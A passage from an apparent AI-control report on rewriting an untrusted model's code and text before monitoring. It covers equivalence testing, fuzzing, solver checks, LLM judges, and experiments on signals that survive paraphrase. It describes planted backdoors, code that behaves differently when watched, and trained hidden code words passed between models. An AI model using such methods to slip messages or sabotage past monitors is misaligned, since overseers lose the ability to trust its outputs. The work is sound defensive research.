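If *Q* finishes on *x*, *A* and *B* behave the same. If *Q* runs forever, *B* never prints anything. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether *Q* finishes by comparing *A* with *B*.

Every equivalence checker must sometimes make a mistake, give up or run forever. Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench* that existing techniques concentrate on particular kinds of program. Trying every input is rarely practical, since a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

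### Comparing text and syntax

CodeBLEU, a common similarity score, compares the wording, structure and data flow of two programs. Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) used it in *JSDEOBSBENCH*, which tests how well language models clean up deliberately scrambled JavaScript. In one case, CodeLlama's rewrite of a piece of malware scored only 0.09 against the original, even though both versions downloaded a program from a remote server, saved it in a temporary folder and ran it. The score was low because the model had replaced meaningless names and decoded the text.

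The score can also be misleadingly high. Changing `>=` to `>` in a long program barely lowers the score, even if the change lets an attacker in. Paraphrasing is supposed to change the wording, so a very high score may only mean the rewriter changed too little.

Checking the syntax isn't enough either. Across the six models that Chen, Jin and Lin tested, about 97% of the rewrites had valid syntax, but only 63% passed their tests. For a small Mistral model, the figures were 97% and 30%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

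### Running existing tests

A test detects a change only if the two versions behave differently on its input. In one example from *JSDEOBSBENCH*, a program reads three numbers and prints the third, first and second. A model's rewrite prints the second, first and third. On the input `1 2 3`, the original prints `3 1 2` and the rewrite prints `2 1 3`. On `1 2 2`, both print `2 1 2`, so a test with that input would pass.

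Existing tests missed about a fifth of the behaviour-changing refactorings in Dristi and Dwyer's study. The tests may be worse in oversight, because new code often comes with only the tests the source model wrote. A source model that planted a defect could leave out the test inputs that reveal it.

Operators should also run the tests on both the original and the rewrite. If only the rewrite passes a test, the rewriter has probably fixed something, which testing the rewrite alone would not show.

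### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential testing doesn't need a list of expected results, because the original program supplies them. In their refactoring study, Dristi and Dwyer defined equivalence on a set of inputs *I* produced by a fuzzer. With *P* for the original and *R* for the rewrite, their definition is

$$\text{Eq}(P, R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(i) = R(i) \text{ for every } i \in I, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

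Fidelity requires both versions to behave the same on every permitted input, while testing compares them only on the inputs we tried. A single mismatch proves that they differ, but they can match on every test and still differ on an untested input.

A fuzzer produces random bytes, and most programs would reject these as input. For the refactoring study, the researchers relied on input rules that GPT-4 had suggested and people had checked. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) automate this step in *DIFUZZI*, a tool for Python and Java:

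1. A language model reads the original program and an example input, then writes a generator that turns random bytes into suitable inputs. For a search function that needs a sorted list, the generator produces sorted lists and a number to look for.
2. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and checks that the original program runs normally on the results. If a check fails, the model tries to fix the generator, and the tool gives up after three attempts.
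3. The fuzzer runs both versions on the same inputs until it has tried 1,000 different ones or 60 seconds have passed.

The tool reports the inputs on which the versions differ, along with the share of inputs *X* on which they agree:

$$\text{sim}(P, R) = \frac{|\{x \in X : P(x) \simeq R(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Here ≃ means that the outputs are identical or that both programs fail.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs. In half of them, one program was a copy of the other with a single small change. In the rest, the second program was a separately written solution to the same problem. They also asked three language models to judge the pairs without running the programs, and to give inputs on which the two would differ.

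| Method | Different pairs detected, one small change | Different pairs detected, separate solutions | Suggested inputs that really showed a difference, separate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUZZI | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 95% | 51% | 11% |

DIFUZZI's suggested inputs are always valid because it has already run them. The researchers used the benchmarks' own tests to decide which pairs were different, so the table leaves out any differences those tests missed.

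DIFUZZI has two important gaps for security work. It compares only return values or printed output, so it would not detect a rewrite that stopped deleting a temporary file containing a password. Its generators are also designed to produce inputs that the original handles normally, and only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made an original program fail. Many vulnerabilities appear only on malformed inputs, so operators would need a second generator that produces such inputs to detect a rewrite that fixes a vulnerability.

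Some mismatches are harmless. A program that uses the time or random numbers may produce different output each time it runs, so operators need to fix those values before comparing outputs. Regrouping a sum can also change the result because of rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Operators should decide beforehand whether to accept such differences.

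### What 2,000 matching inputs show

Suppose two versions disagree on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a generator produces. If the generator draws *n* inputs independently, the chance that the versions agree on all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the original and rewritten code agree on all 2,000 test inputs, operators can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on no more than about 0.15% of inputs drawn the same way.

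The last condition matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Difference between the versions | Inputs that reveal it | Chance that 2,000 random inputs include one |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`, with ages from 0 to 120 | 1 in 121 | Over 99.9999% |
| The same change, with any 32-bit number as the age | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 1 in 2 million |
| A backdoor that opens for one 64-bit number | About 5 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ |

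Tests using one generator will almost certainly reveal the age bug, while tests using the other almost certainly won't. More computing power wouldn't help much with the backdoor, because trying every 64-bit number at a million inputs per second would take about 585,000 years.

A low disagreement rate also gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the input. Even if a backdoor opens for only one number in 10¹⁹, an attacker who knows that number can open it every time.

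### How far coverage guidance helps

DIFUZZI's fuzzer records which branches of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it. Because later inputs depend on earlier ones, the 0.15% bound doesn't strictly apply to this kind of testing. Operators who want the bound need a separate run with independent inputs.

Guidance helps most when the fuzzer can detect partial progress. Suppose a hidden branch runs only if the input starts with "open", and the program checks one letter at a time. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts. A guided fuzzer can keep each correct letter and move on to the next, so it needs about 256 attempts per letter, or roughly 1,000 in total.

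If the program compares the whole word at once, an almost correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values the program compares and trying them as inputs. This fails if the program applies a cryptographic hash to the input before comparing it, because the stored hash doesn't reveal which input would match.

DIFUZZI measures coverage in both versions, which should help detect silent repairs. If the rewriter has deleted a suspicious branch, reaching that branch in the original still counts toward coverage. The tool also reports branches that no input reached, so someone can inspect them directly.

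But tests can reach every branch and still miss a bug that only certain values trigger. One rewrite of `decode6` failed only on enormous grids, although ordinary inputs run the same line of code. On average, DIFUZZI's inputs reached 96% of the branches in the original Python programs and 99% in the Java ones, yet they still missed 8% of the separately written solutions that behaved differently.

### Running untrusted code safely

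Differential testing runs the source model's code before anyone has approved it, so operators have to isolate the code from anything it could damage. Chen, Jin and Lin ran their programs in Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. A virtual machine with no network access and no real passwords is safer, because a container shares the core of the operating system with its host. Operators should also reset the machine before each run, because a file left behind by one version could change how the other behaves.

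An isolated machine can also record behaviour that never appears in the output. Chen, Jin and Lin had no tests for their malware samples, so they logged actions such as writing a file or requesting a web address, and compared the logs from before and after rewriting. The best language model preserved the logged behaviour in 25% of cases, compared with 84% and 86% for two rule-based tools.

Logging can miss some behaviour because a program may act differently when it detects monitoring. One of the obfuscation methods in *JSDEOBSBENCH* adds code that changes the program's behaviour if a debugger is running. If a backdoor in the source model's program stayed inactive during the check, the program would match a rewrite that had no backdoor.

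### Proving that two versions agree

Symbolic equivalence checking considers many inputs at once. A tool replaces the input with a symbol, turns each version into a formula, and asks a solver whether any permitted input makes the results differ:

$$\text{Is there an } x \in D \text{ such that } O(P, x) \neq O(R, x)?$$

The usual tool for this check is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Here it looks for an input on which the original and rewritten code behave differently. If it finds one, the versions are not equivalent. If it proves that none exists, they agree on every input the conditions cover. The solver can also run out of time before doing either.

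For `age >= 18` and `age > 18`, the solver quickly finds 18, the input on which they differ. It can find a secret 64-bit number just as easily if the program compares the input directly with that number, because the number appears in the formula. Random testing would almost certainly miss it.

Loops are harder to check because the tool may be unable to determine how many times they will run. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) explains that many tools therefore check each loop for only a fixed number of rounds. If the limit is eight, the tool misses any difference that first appears after the eighth round. Large functions can also overwhelm the solver, and code that calls an outside service has no complete formula.

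Compiler engineers use this kind of check in translation validation, which *IRONPROOF* (2026) traces to Pnueli and colleagues. Proving that a compiler is correct for every program is very hard, so translation validation checks each translation separately. This suits language models because nobody can prove in advance that a model will always preserve behaviour. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, argues that whenever a language model rewrites code directly, something else has to validate the result.

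Alive2, a tool of this kind, has found real errors in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. *IRONPROOF* applies the idea to programs translated from COBOL to Python, using a solver to check the translation and a language model to correct errors. Paraphrasing within one language should be easier to check, because both versions follow the same rules.

Alive2, a compiler tool, can approve a paraphrase that changes what the code does. It checks refinement, meaning that the new version does only things the original allowed. In C, a program that writes past the end of its memory has undefined behaviour, so the language allows any result. A rewrite that adds the missing bounds check therefore passes, even though it has repaired a vulnerability. Operators can catch this by swapping the two versions and checking again, because the original doesn't refine the repaired rewrite.

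Proof assistants such as Lean can handle loops of any length, but people usually have to write the proofs, which takes time and expertise. An untrusted language model could write them instead, because Lean checks every step. Operators still have to trust that the formulas correctly describe the original and rewritten programs.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare two programs without running them, so it can be used on code that is hard to test or to prove equivalent. To measure how reliable this is, Wei and colleagues gave 17 models 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories. Half the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

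| Kind of pair | Best model | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| C programs, with unused or used code removed | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| GPU programs, with the calculation reorganized | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| Short assembly programs, heavily optimized | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Python, different algorithms | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| Python, variables renamed | 91.5% | 76.4% |
| Python, different algorithms and renamed variables | 83.2% | 67.0% |

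OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate model overall at judging whether two programs were equivalent, at 78.0%. When a program had been heavily reorganized, the models tended to call the two versions different. On GPU programs, o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the pairs that behaved differently but only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs.

o3-mini could also make the opposite mistake and classify programs as equivalent when they were not. Wei and colleagues took a pair of equivalent GPU programs that it had classified correctly and deleted one of the two commands that make parallel parts of the program wait for each other. Whichever command they deleted, o3-mini still classified the programs as equivalent. It identified the problem only after a hint that synchronization commands were missing.

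These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer results on small changes are much better. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five simple edits to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping plus and minus. Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the edited program behaved like the original in 99.7% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.6% after one edit and 60.7% after five. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.7%, but correctly identified the edit that had changed the behaviour only 54.4% of the time.

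Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *MLIRBench*, which uses an intermediate language for compilers. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly labelled 92.7% of program pairs as equivalent, different or faulty, but scored only 5 out of 10 for predicting what the programs would produce. The benchmark ran each pair on only one set of inputs, so some pairs labelled equivalent may behave differently on other inputs.

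Models still struggle to judge whether separately written programs behave the same way. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of human-written solutions to programming-contest problems. Mistral-7B called almost every pair equivalent, so it got 100% of the equivalent same-language pairs right but only 2% to 3% of the non-equivalent ones. The best model, o4-mini, wrongly accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. It also changed its answer between runs in 18% of 900 cases.

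Sun and colleagues then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models also misjudged 24 of these pairs. Some of these apparent mistakes may not be real, because the researchers found problems with the benchmark's answers in 17 of the 72 cases they analysed in detail.

A paraphrase usually keeps the same algorithm but changes many lines, so it probably falls between *SCRBench*'s small edits and these separate solutions. None of the studies tested paraphrases of a stronger model's code.

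### When the judge is no stronger than the rewriter

An operator who trusts only weak models may use the same model, or two similar ones, to rewrite code and to judge the result. If the rewriter deletes a check as unnecessary, the judge may accept the deletion for the same reason, so its approval adds little evidence that the code still behaves like the original.

As a made-up example, suppose 20% of rewrites change the program's behaviour, and the judge accepts every faithful rewrite. If the judge misses 20% of the changes, about 5% of the rewrites it approves are unfaithful. If it misses 80% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the rewriter, the figure rises to about 17%. Operators therefore need to know how often the judge catches this particular rewriter's mistakes, not just how accurate it is overall.

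A stronger model might understand the code better, but the operators may not trust it. They can still use it to look for differences. If it claims that the versions differ on a certain input, the operators can check by running both on that input. They can't check a claim that the versions are equivalent as easily. Asking for such inputs and running them is also the safest way to use a weak judge, since only 11% of the inputs that Qwen 2.5 Coder suggested for separately written solutions showed a difference.

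### What a mismatch says about sabotage

When the original and rewritten code behave differently, in most cases the rewriter has probably made a mistake rather than removed something the source model planted.

Suppose the source model sabotages 1 output in 1,000, and 20% of honest outputs behave differently after rewriting. The second rate is near the lower end of what Dristi and Dwyer found for refactoring. Assume as well that every sabotaged output produces a mismatch, which is the most favourable case for the check. Out of 100,000 outputs:

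- 100 are sabotaged, and all 100 produce a mismatch.
- 99,900 are honest, and 19,980 of them produce a mismatch.

The chance that a mismatch comes from a sabotaged output is therefore

$$\frac{100}{100 + 19{,}980} \approx 0.5\%.$$

In reality the chance is lower, because the rewriter will sometimes preserve the sabotage and the two versions will match. A match shows only that the rewriter was faithful to the original, including any backdoor in it.

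Mismatches are stronger evidence of sabotage when the rewriter makes fewer mistakes. If only 1% of honest rewrites differed from the original, up to 9% of mismatches would come from sabotage, and if only 0.1% differed, up to half would.

A mismatch is good evidence of a bad rewrite, even when it is weak evidence of sabotage. The operators can reject that version and ask for another, so a false alarm about the source model wastes only some time and computing. *ForTress* (2026) describes an earlier system that sends the model the inputs on which two versions differ, so that it can repair its translation. The operators should then test the new version on fresh inputs, since the model may have fixed only the cases it saw.

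Repeated failures deserve more attention. If each honest rewrite had an independent 20% chance of behaving differently from the original, three would all do so only 0.8% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because difficult code keeps causing mistakes. But if several rewrites differ from the original in the same way on the same input, they may all be repairing a defect in the original.

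When the original and the rewrite treat an input differently, the most useful step is to examine that input and decide which version is right. For the input `/srv/database/x` in the path check, the original serves a file that the rewrite refuses to serve. The original is wrong, so the operators have found a real vulnerability, whether or not the source model put it there on purpose.

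## Limiting what the rewriter may change

Giving the rewriter less to write can prevent many mistakes that operators would otherwise have to find with tests and comparisons. In the earlier example of a 400-line file with a 0.5% risk per line, the chance of a change in behaviour would fall from 87% to 18% if the model wrote only 40 lines and a program copied the rest, assuming those 40 lines are no harder than the others.

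The price is that more of the source model's wording survives, along with any signal in it.

### Rewriting code by fixed rules

Some rewording needs no language model. In canonicalization, a parser turns a program into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure but not its layout, and a printer turns the tree back into text in one standard style. Programs that differ only in spacing or line breaks come out identical, so any signal in the layout is lost. Other fixed rules can remove comments or replace names.

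Each rule preserves something definite, provided that the tool has no bugs. The exceptions below are for Python.

| Rule | What it preserves | Where it can still cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Parse and reprint | The syntax tree, and so the program's logic | Line numbers in error reports change |
| Remove comments | Everything Python runs | Some other tools read instructions from comments |
| Remove docstrings (built-in descriptions of functions) | The results of ordinary code | Programs that display their own documentation |
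| Remove type hints | The results of ordinary code | Some web frameworks use the hints to check users' input |
| Rename parameters and local variables | Which value each name refers to | Code elsewhere that passes an argument by its old name |

Even a fixed rule, such as the type-hint rule, can delete a security check. Operators need to know which libraries a program uses before they apply the type-hint rule to it.

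In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether models recognize their own code by its style. They applied all five rules to 3,084 short Python programs by 12 models. Their tool kept text strings and the names of top-level functions, and the share of programs that passed their tests stayed the same. After the rewriting, ten of the 12 results they retested were at chance level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer preferred its own solutions. But a simple classifier trained for the task could still tell most pairs of models apart, so the rules had removed only some of the differences.

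One version of the tool missed some names, and a later one broke import statements inside functions. But unlike a language model, a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so one good test can expose it.

A rewriter that changes a name also has to change it everywhere it is used. *TokDrift* (2025), which tests models on code with altered names and spacing, changes each name in the declarations, entry points and tests together.

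A rule can also lose information by design. *SEMA-GUARD* (2026), a vulnerability detector for assembly code, groups constants into broad intervals. Limits of 64 and 65 could fall in the same interval, which would hide an off-by-one error. *AsmRAG* (2026), a malware detector, keeps the exact constants because they identify loop limits and cryptographic values. A rewriting step meant to preserve fidelity should keep them too.

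*CARE* (2026) applies fixed rules to shell commands, the typed instructions that an AI agent sends to a computer, before a checker reads them. The rules unwrap nested commands and standardize quotation marks. They are idempotent (a second pass changes nothing), so operators can quickly test for some kinds of bug by running a rule twice.

### Letting the model propose edits

In edit-only rewriting, the model produces a list of changes, and a program applies them to the original and copies everything else. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, LaserTagger. The model marks each word to be kept or deleted, and may insert a phrase from a list of 500 before it.

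Malmi and colleagues compared LaserTagger's worst outputs with those of a model that wrote every word itself. Only the second model invented words or repeated phrases, but both could still produce misleading text. In one example, "was in no way responsible" became "was responsible", a change that requires deleting only three words. The researchers also note that LaserTagger can hardly reorder text and doesn't suit complete paraphrasing.

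Newer editing models learn to correct text, which is undesirable in a rewriter. *Reviser* (2026) presents a model that writes by moving a cursor, typing and deleting. When versions trained to correct themselves wrote freely, GPT-2 assigned a median probability of 0.002 to the tokens they deleted and 0.085 to the tokens they kept. Bugs also tend to be improbable tokens, so a model like this could repair them.

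It might overlook a missing check, though. In *AutoIndexer* (2026), a model trained on chains of edits exactly repaired 53 of 100 texts that needed a deletion, but it attempted an edit in only 43% of cases where the text lacked something. Both papers' results come from small tests on ordinary text, so they are only weak evidence about code.

Edit-only rewriting therefore records repairs but doesn't prevent them. If a model adds a slash to the path check, the slash appears in the list of edits, where a reviewer or a program can find it. Small edits still need checking, as DeGPT-Qwen's changes to decompiled code showed.

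A program should do the copying. *ZINA* (2025), a paper on marking errors in image descriptions, points out that a model asked to repeat a sentence with tags inserted must reproduce every word, and that one mistake can make the output unusable. ZINA's model only identifies the errors, and a fixed function inserts the tags.

### Protecting exact values

Operators can also lock the parts of a text that must not change:

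1. A program finds numbers with their units, text strings, file names and formulas.
2. It replaces each one with a marker, such as `VALUE_1`.
3. The model rewords the text around the markers.
4. The program checks that each marker appears exactly once, then restores the original values.

Unlike PARSE, which checks for its listed facts after rewriting, this method hides the values from the model. For the web server with the header limit, the model would receive "The server does not reject headers over VALUE_1 unless strict mode is on," so it could not change 64 KB to 64 MB.

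Even if values are locked behind placeholders such as VALUE_1, the rewriter could still change "over VALUE_1" to "under VALUE_1", or swap two values in a longer sentence. Operators could also lock "not", "over" and "unless", but each locked word leaves less to reword. Anything the source model hid inside a locked value also survives the rewrite.

### A compiler that rewrites and a model that points

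Google's CASCADE takes the rewriting away from the model altogether. Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, describe how the company uses it to clean up disguised JavaScript. Malware developers often use a tool called Obfuscator.IO, which moves a program's text strings into a table and replaces each one with a calculation that looks it up. CASCADE reverses this in five steps:

1. A pattern-matching rule selects files that Obfuscator.IO has probably processed.
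2. A program numbers the statements at the top level of the file. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns the numbers of three of them: the one that holds the table, the one that puts the table in order, and the one that fetches a string from it.
3. A program checks that the three statements depend on one another in the expected way and on nothing else in the file. If they don't, it discards Gemini's answer.
4. CASCADE loads the three statements into an isolated JavaScript engine, where it can call the file's own fetching function.
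5. JSIR, a compiler framework, traces constant values through the rest of the program and replaces each lookup with the string it returns.

Suppose the disguised program contains `x(439, 101)`, where `x` subtracts 1 from its first argument and fetches the string with that number. JSIR computes 439 − 1 = 438, and the engine returns "Hello World!" for 438. JSIR then puts that text into the program, so Gemini writes none of it.

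The researchers disguised about 2,900 ordinary JavaScript files at each of four settings.

| Obfuscator.IO setting | Gemini gave an answer | Answers that were correct | Files that JSIR finished | Strings restored per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 99.97% | 99.83% | 128 |
| Low | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 150 |
| Medium | 99.42% | 99.73% | 98.67% | 1,050 |
| High | 97.68% | 98.54% | 97.38% | 2,493 |
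| All | 99.28% | 99.56% | 98.93% | 945 |

JSIR took 2.3 seconds per file on average. "Finished" means only that it didn't crash or run for more than 60 seconds, so the 98.93% doesn't measure whether the cleaned programs behave like the originals. CASCADE also assumes that the fetching function always returns the same string for the same number, which is true of Obfuscator.IO's code but could be false for a program built differently. So far CASCADE handles only strings hidden by Obfuscator.IO.

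Jiang and colleagues use an example to explain why they didn't let a model do the whole job. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to clean up a program that prints "world hello". The model identified the text correctly in its reasoning but wrote "hello world" in its answer. They suspect it switched the words because it had seen the familiar order far more often in training, which would make this a silent repair.

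The model is still useful because it handles variation in how code is written. An older tool with hand-written rules stopped working when the researchers changed `while (!![])` to the equivalent `while (!false)`.

A paraphrasing system could divide the work in the same way. The model would choose from a list of changes, such as renaming a variable or moving repeated code into a function, and a compiler tool would make the changes and reject any it couldn't show to be safe. The output would still be worth testing, since a rule-based refactoring tool produced the Java program that crashed on an empty array.

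### The path check under two designs

Suppose the source model has put the faulty path check in this function:

```python
# Serve only files inside the data directory
def can_read(path: str) -> bool:
    allowed = path.startswith("/srv/data")
    return allowed
```

Fixed rules like those in *Style, Not Self* would turn it into this:

```python
def can_read(v_0):
    v_1 = v_0.startswith("/srv/data")
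    return v_1
```

The new version still accepts `/srv/database/x`, so the monitor can find the flaw. It no longer has the comment that described the check as if it worked. Its names are less helpful, but here the method call and the string still show what the code does.

When the model can only propose edits and a placeholder protects the string, it receives `path.startswith(VALUE_1)`. It can't insert a slash into the string, but it can still propose `path.startswith(VALUE_1 + "/")`, which repairs the flaw, or `VALUE_1 in path`, which adds a new one. To prevent both changes, the program that applies the edits must also reject any that add a value or change an operator or a function call.

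Under that rule, the model could rename `path` to `requested_path` and reword the comment. The flaw would remain visible, but so would the misleading comment unless the operators removed comments first.

### How much signal survives

Both designs keep the source model's string, method call and order of statements, along with anything hidden in them. Anwar and colleagues used summaries of invented loan applications to measure the conflict between removing a signal and keeping the content. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide one fact about the applicant in each summary and to act on that fact when reading the summary later. They tested six signals, two each in formatting, wording and meaning.

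The original, untrained model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries per signal with each of two prompts. The mild prompt told it to keep the structure and every detail. The aggressive prompt told it to change everything about the form while preserving every fact and expression of doubt.

The table shows how often the trained reader made the right decision after paraphrasing. Before paraphrasing it was right 100% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show how often a judge model found the content intact, based on 100 pairs of texts for each signal and prompt.

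| Signal | Reader correct, mild | Reader correct, aggressive | Content intact, mild | Content intact, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Formatting B | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Wording A | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Wording B | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Meaning A | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Meaning B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Overall | | | 97% | 84% |

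The mild prompt fully removed only one signal. It left both formatting signals almost unchanged, although a fixed rule that standardizes the layout would probably have removed them without changing any facts. The 38% is worse than guessing, perhaps because the paraphraser's word choices led the reader to the wrong answer.

With the aggressive prompt, the rewriter damaged about one summary in six, despite being instructed to preserve everything. It replaced exact sums with vague ones and "full-time" with "permanent". In one summary, it relabelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, which made them 12 times too high.

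To see whether this damage mattered, the researchers trained another copy of the model to approve or reject applications from ordinary summaries, then tested it on 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal. Its accuracy was 69% on the originals, 67% after mild paraphrasing and 66% after aggressive paraphrasing. The best possible score was about 70%, because the researchers had made some of the correct answers unpredictable.

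The three-point loss is small and could be partly chance. But with the aggressive prompt, the judge's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have approved. The paraphrases had blurred details that counted against an applicant, such as high expenses. If a monitor's errors shifted in the same direction, it would approve more dangerous outputs while its overall accuracy barely changed.

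The researchers planted the signals, and loan summaries leave a lot of room for them, so signals that arise on their own may be easier to remove. The paraphraser was also as large as the source model, and a weaker one might do more damage. The same base model judged whether the content had survived, so a different judge might have found more damage.

### Why faithful rewriting can't remove every signal

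The two signals in the meaning survived for a reason that better prompting can't fix. Write *M(x)* for the claims that a text *x* makes, and suppose that a signal depends only on those claims, so that it equals *g(M(x))* for some rule *g*. A faithful rewrite *y* makes the same claims, so

$$M(y) = M(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(M(y)) = g(M(x)).$$

The same argument applies to code if we replace claims with observable behaviour. The rewriter could remove such a signal only by changing what the text says or what the program does.

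A faithful paraphrase can also carry signals from the model that wrote it. For example, a model fond of dolphins passed on that preference through paraphrases of unrelated sentences. Gisler and colleagues found that the preference also passed through paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins. A copy trained on the paraphrased insults named dolphins as its favourite animal about 18 percentage points more often than the comparison copy, nearly the same increase as with unrelated sentences.

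A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted. Nobody systematically checked the paraphrases' fidelity by hand, so they may still contain small shifts in meaning. The preference came from the rewriter, not from the text it was given, so letting a rewriter change more wording may add more of its own habits to the text.

### Training a paraphraser for both aims

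The loan experiment relied on prompts, and a model trained to remove signals while keeping the content might do better. Anwar and colleagues tried this on the simple task of tracking a series of coin flips. They had trained the source model to use code words for heads and tails. Only one of the two readers knew the code words.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to paraphrase the source model's working, with a reward that depended on how well each reader answered. Let *e* be 1 if a reader answers correctly with the paraphrase and 0 if not, and let *d* be the same without it. The subscript *K* marks the reader who knows the code and *N* the one who doesn't, and *b* shows whether the first reader is right with the original text. The reward was

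$$r = -\big[(e_K - d_K) - (e_N - d_N)\big] - \max(0,\, b_K - e_K),$$

with a further penalty for a badly formatted answer. The first part favours paraphrases that help the uninformed reader as much as the informed one. The second penalizes paraphrases that make the informed reader do worse.

Within 50 training steps, the paraphraser replaced the code words with plain statements of heads or tails. Knowing the code then gave almost no advantage, and the informed reader still did well. A version trained without the first part of the reward kept the code words.

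This is encouraging for a model with only 3 billion parameters, but a list of coin flips contains little that a paraphrase could damage. The reward checked only the final answer, so in a longer text the paraphraser could alter other claims without losing reward. Training also needed correct answers and a reader that knew the code. Operators could use the source model as that reader, but it might answer badly on purpose. The study doesn't show whether the paraphraser could handle a code it hadn't trained on.

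The trained paraphraser also made the signal readable instead of deleting it. That helps a monitor detect what the source model is hiding, but not operators who want to stop a message from reaching another AI agent, because the agent can now read it too.

### Code, formulas and prose

Code suits the strictest designs because compilers can parse it and operators can run it. Operators can first reprint the code in a standard layout, remove comments, and give local variables neutral names. If they need to disguise more of the source model's style, a model can choose further changes for a compiler tool to make. Differential testing can then catch mistakes in the tools.

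A model shouldn't retype formulas. A program can copy them exactly, or a computer algebra system can put them into a standard form. However, an algebra system can lose a condition. For example, simplifying (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1) to *x* + 1 is correct except at *x* = 1, where the original has no value. If the formula is part of a safety argument, exact copying is better.

For prose, fixed rules can standardize the layout, and locked markers can protect numbers, units, names and formulas. A language model still has to reword the remaining sentences, and no tool can guarantee that it preserves their meaning. Light rewording may be enough if the operators are mainly worried that a monitor will favour its own style. If they fear messages deliberately encoded in the wording, they need heavier rewording, and should have a separate reviewer compare the claims in the two versions before relying on the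 monitor's verdict.
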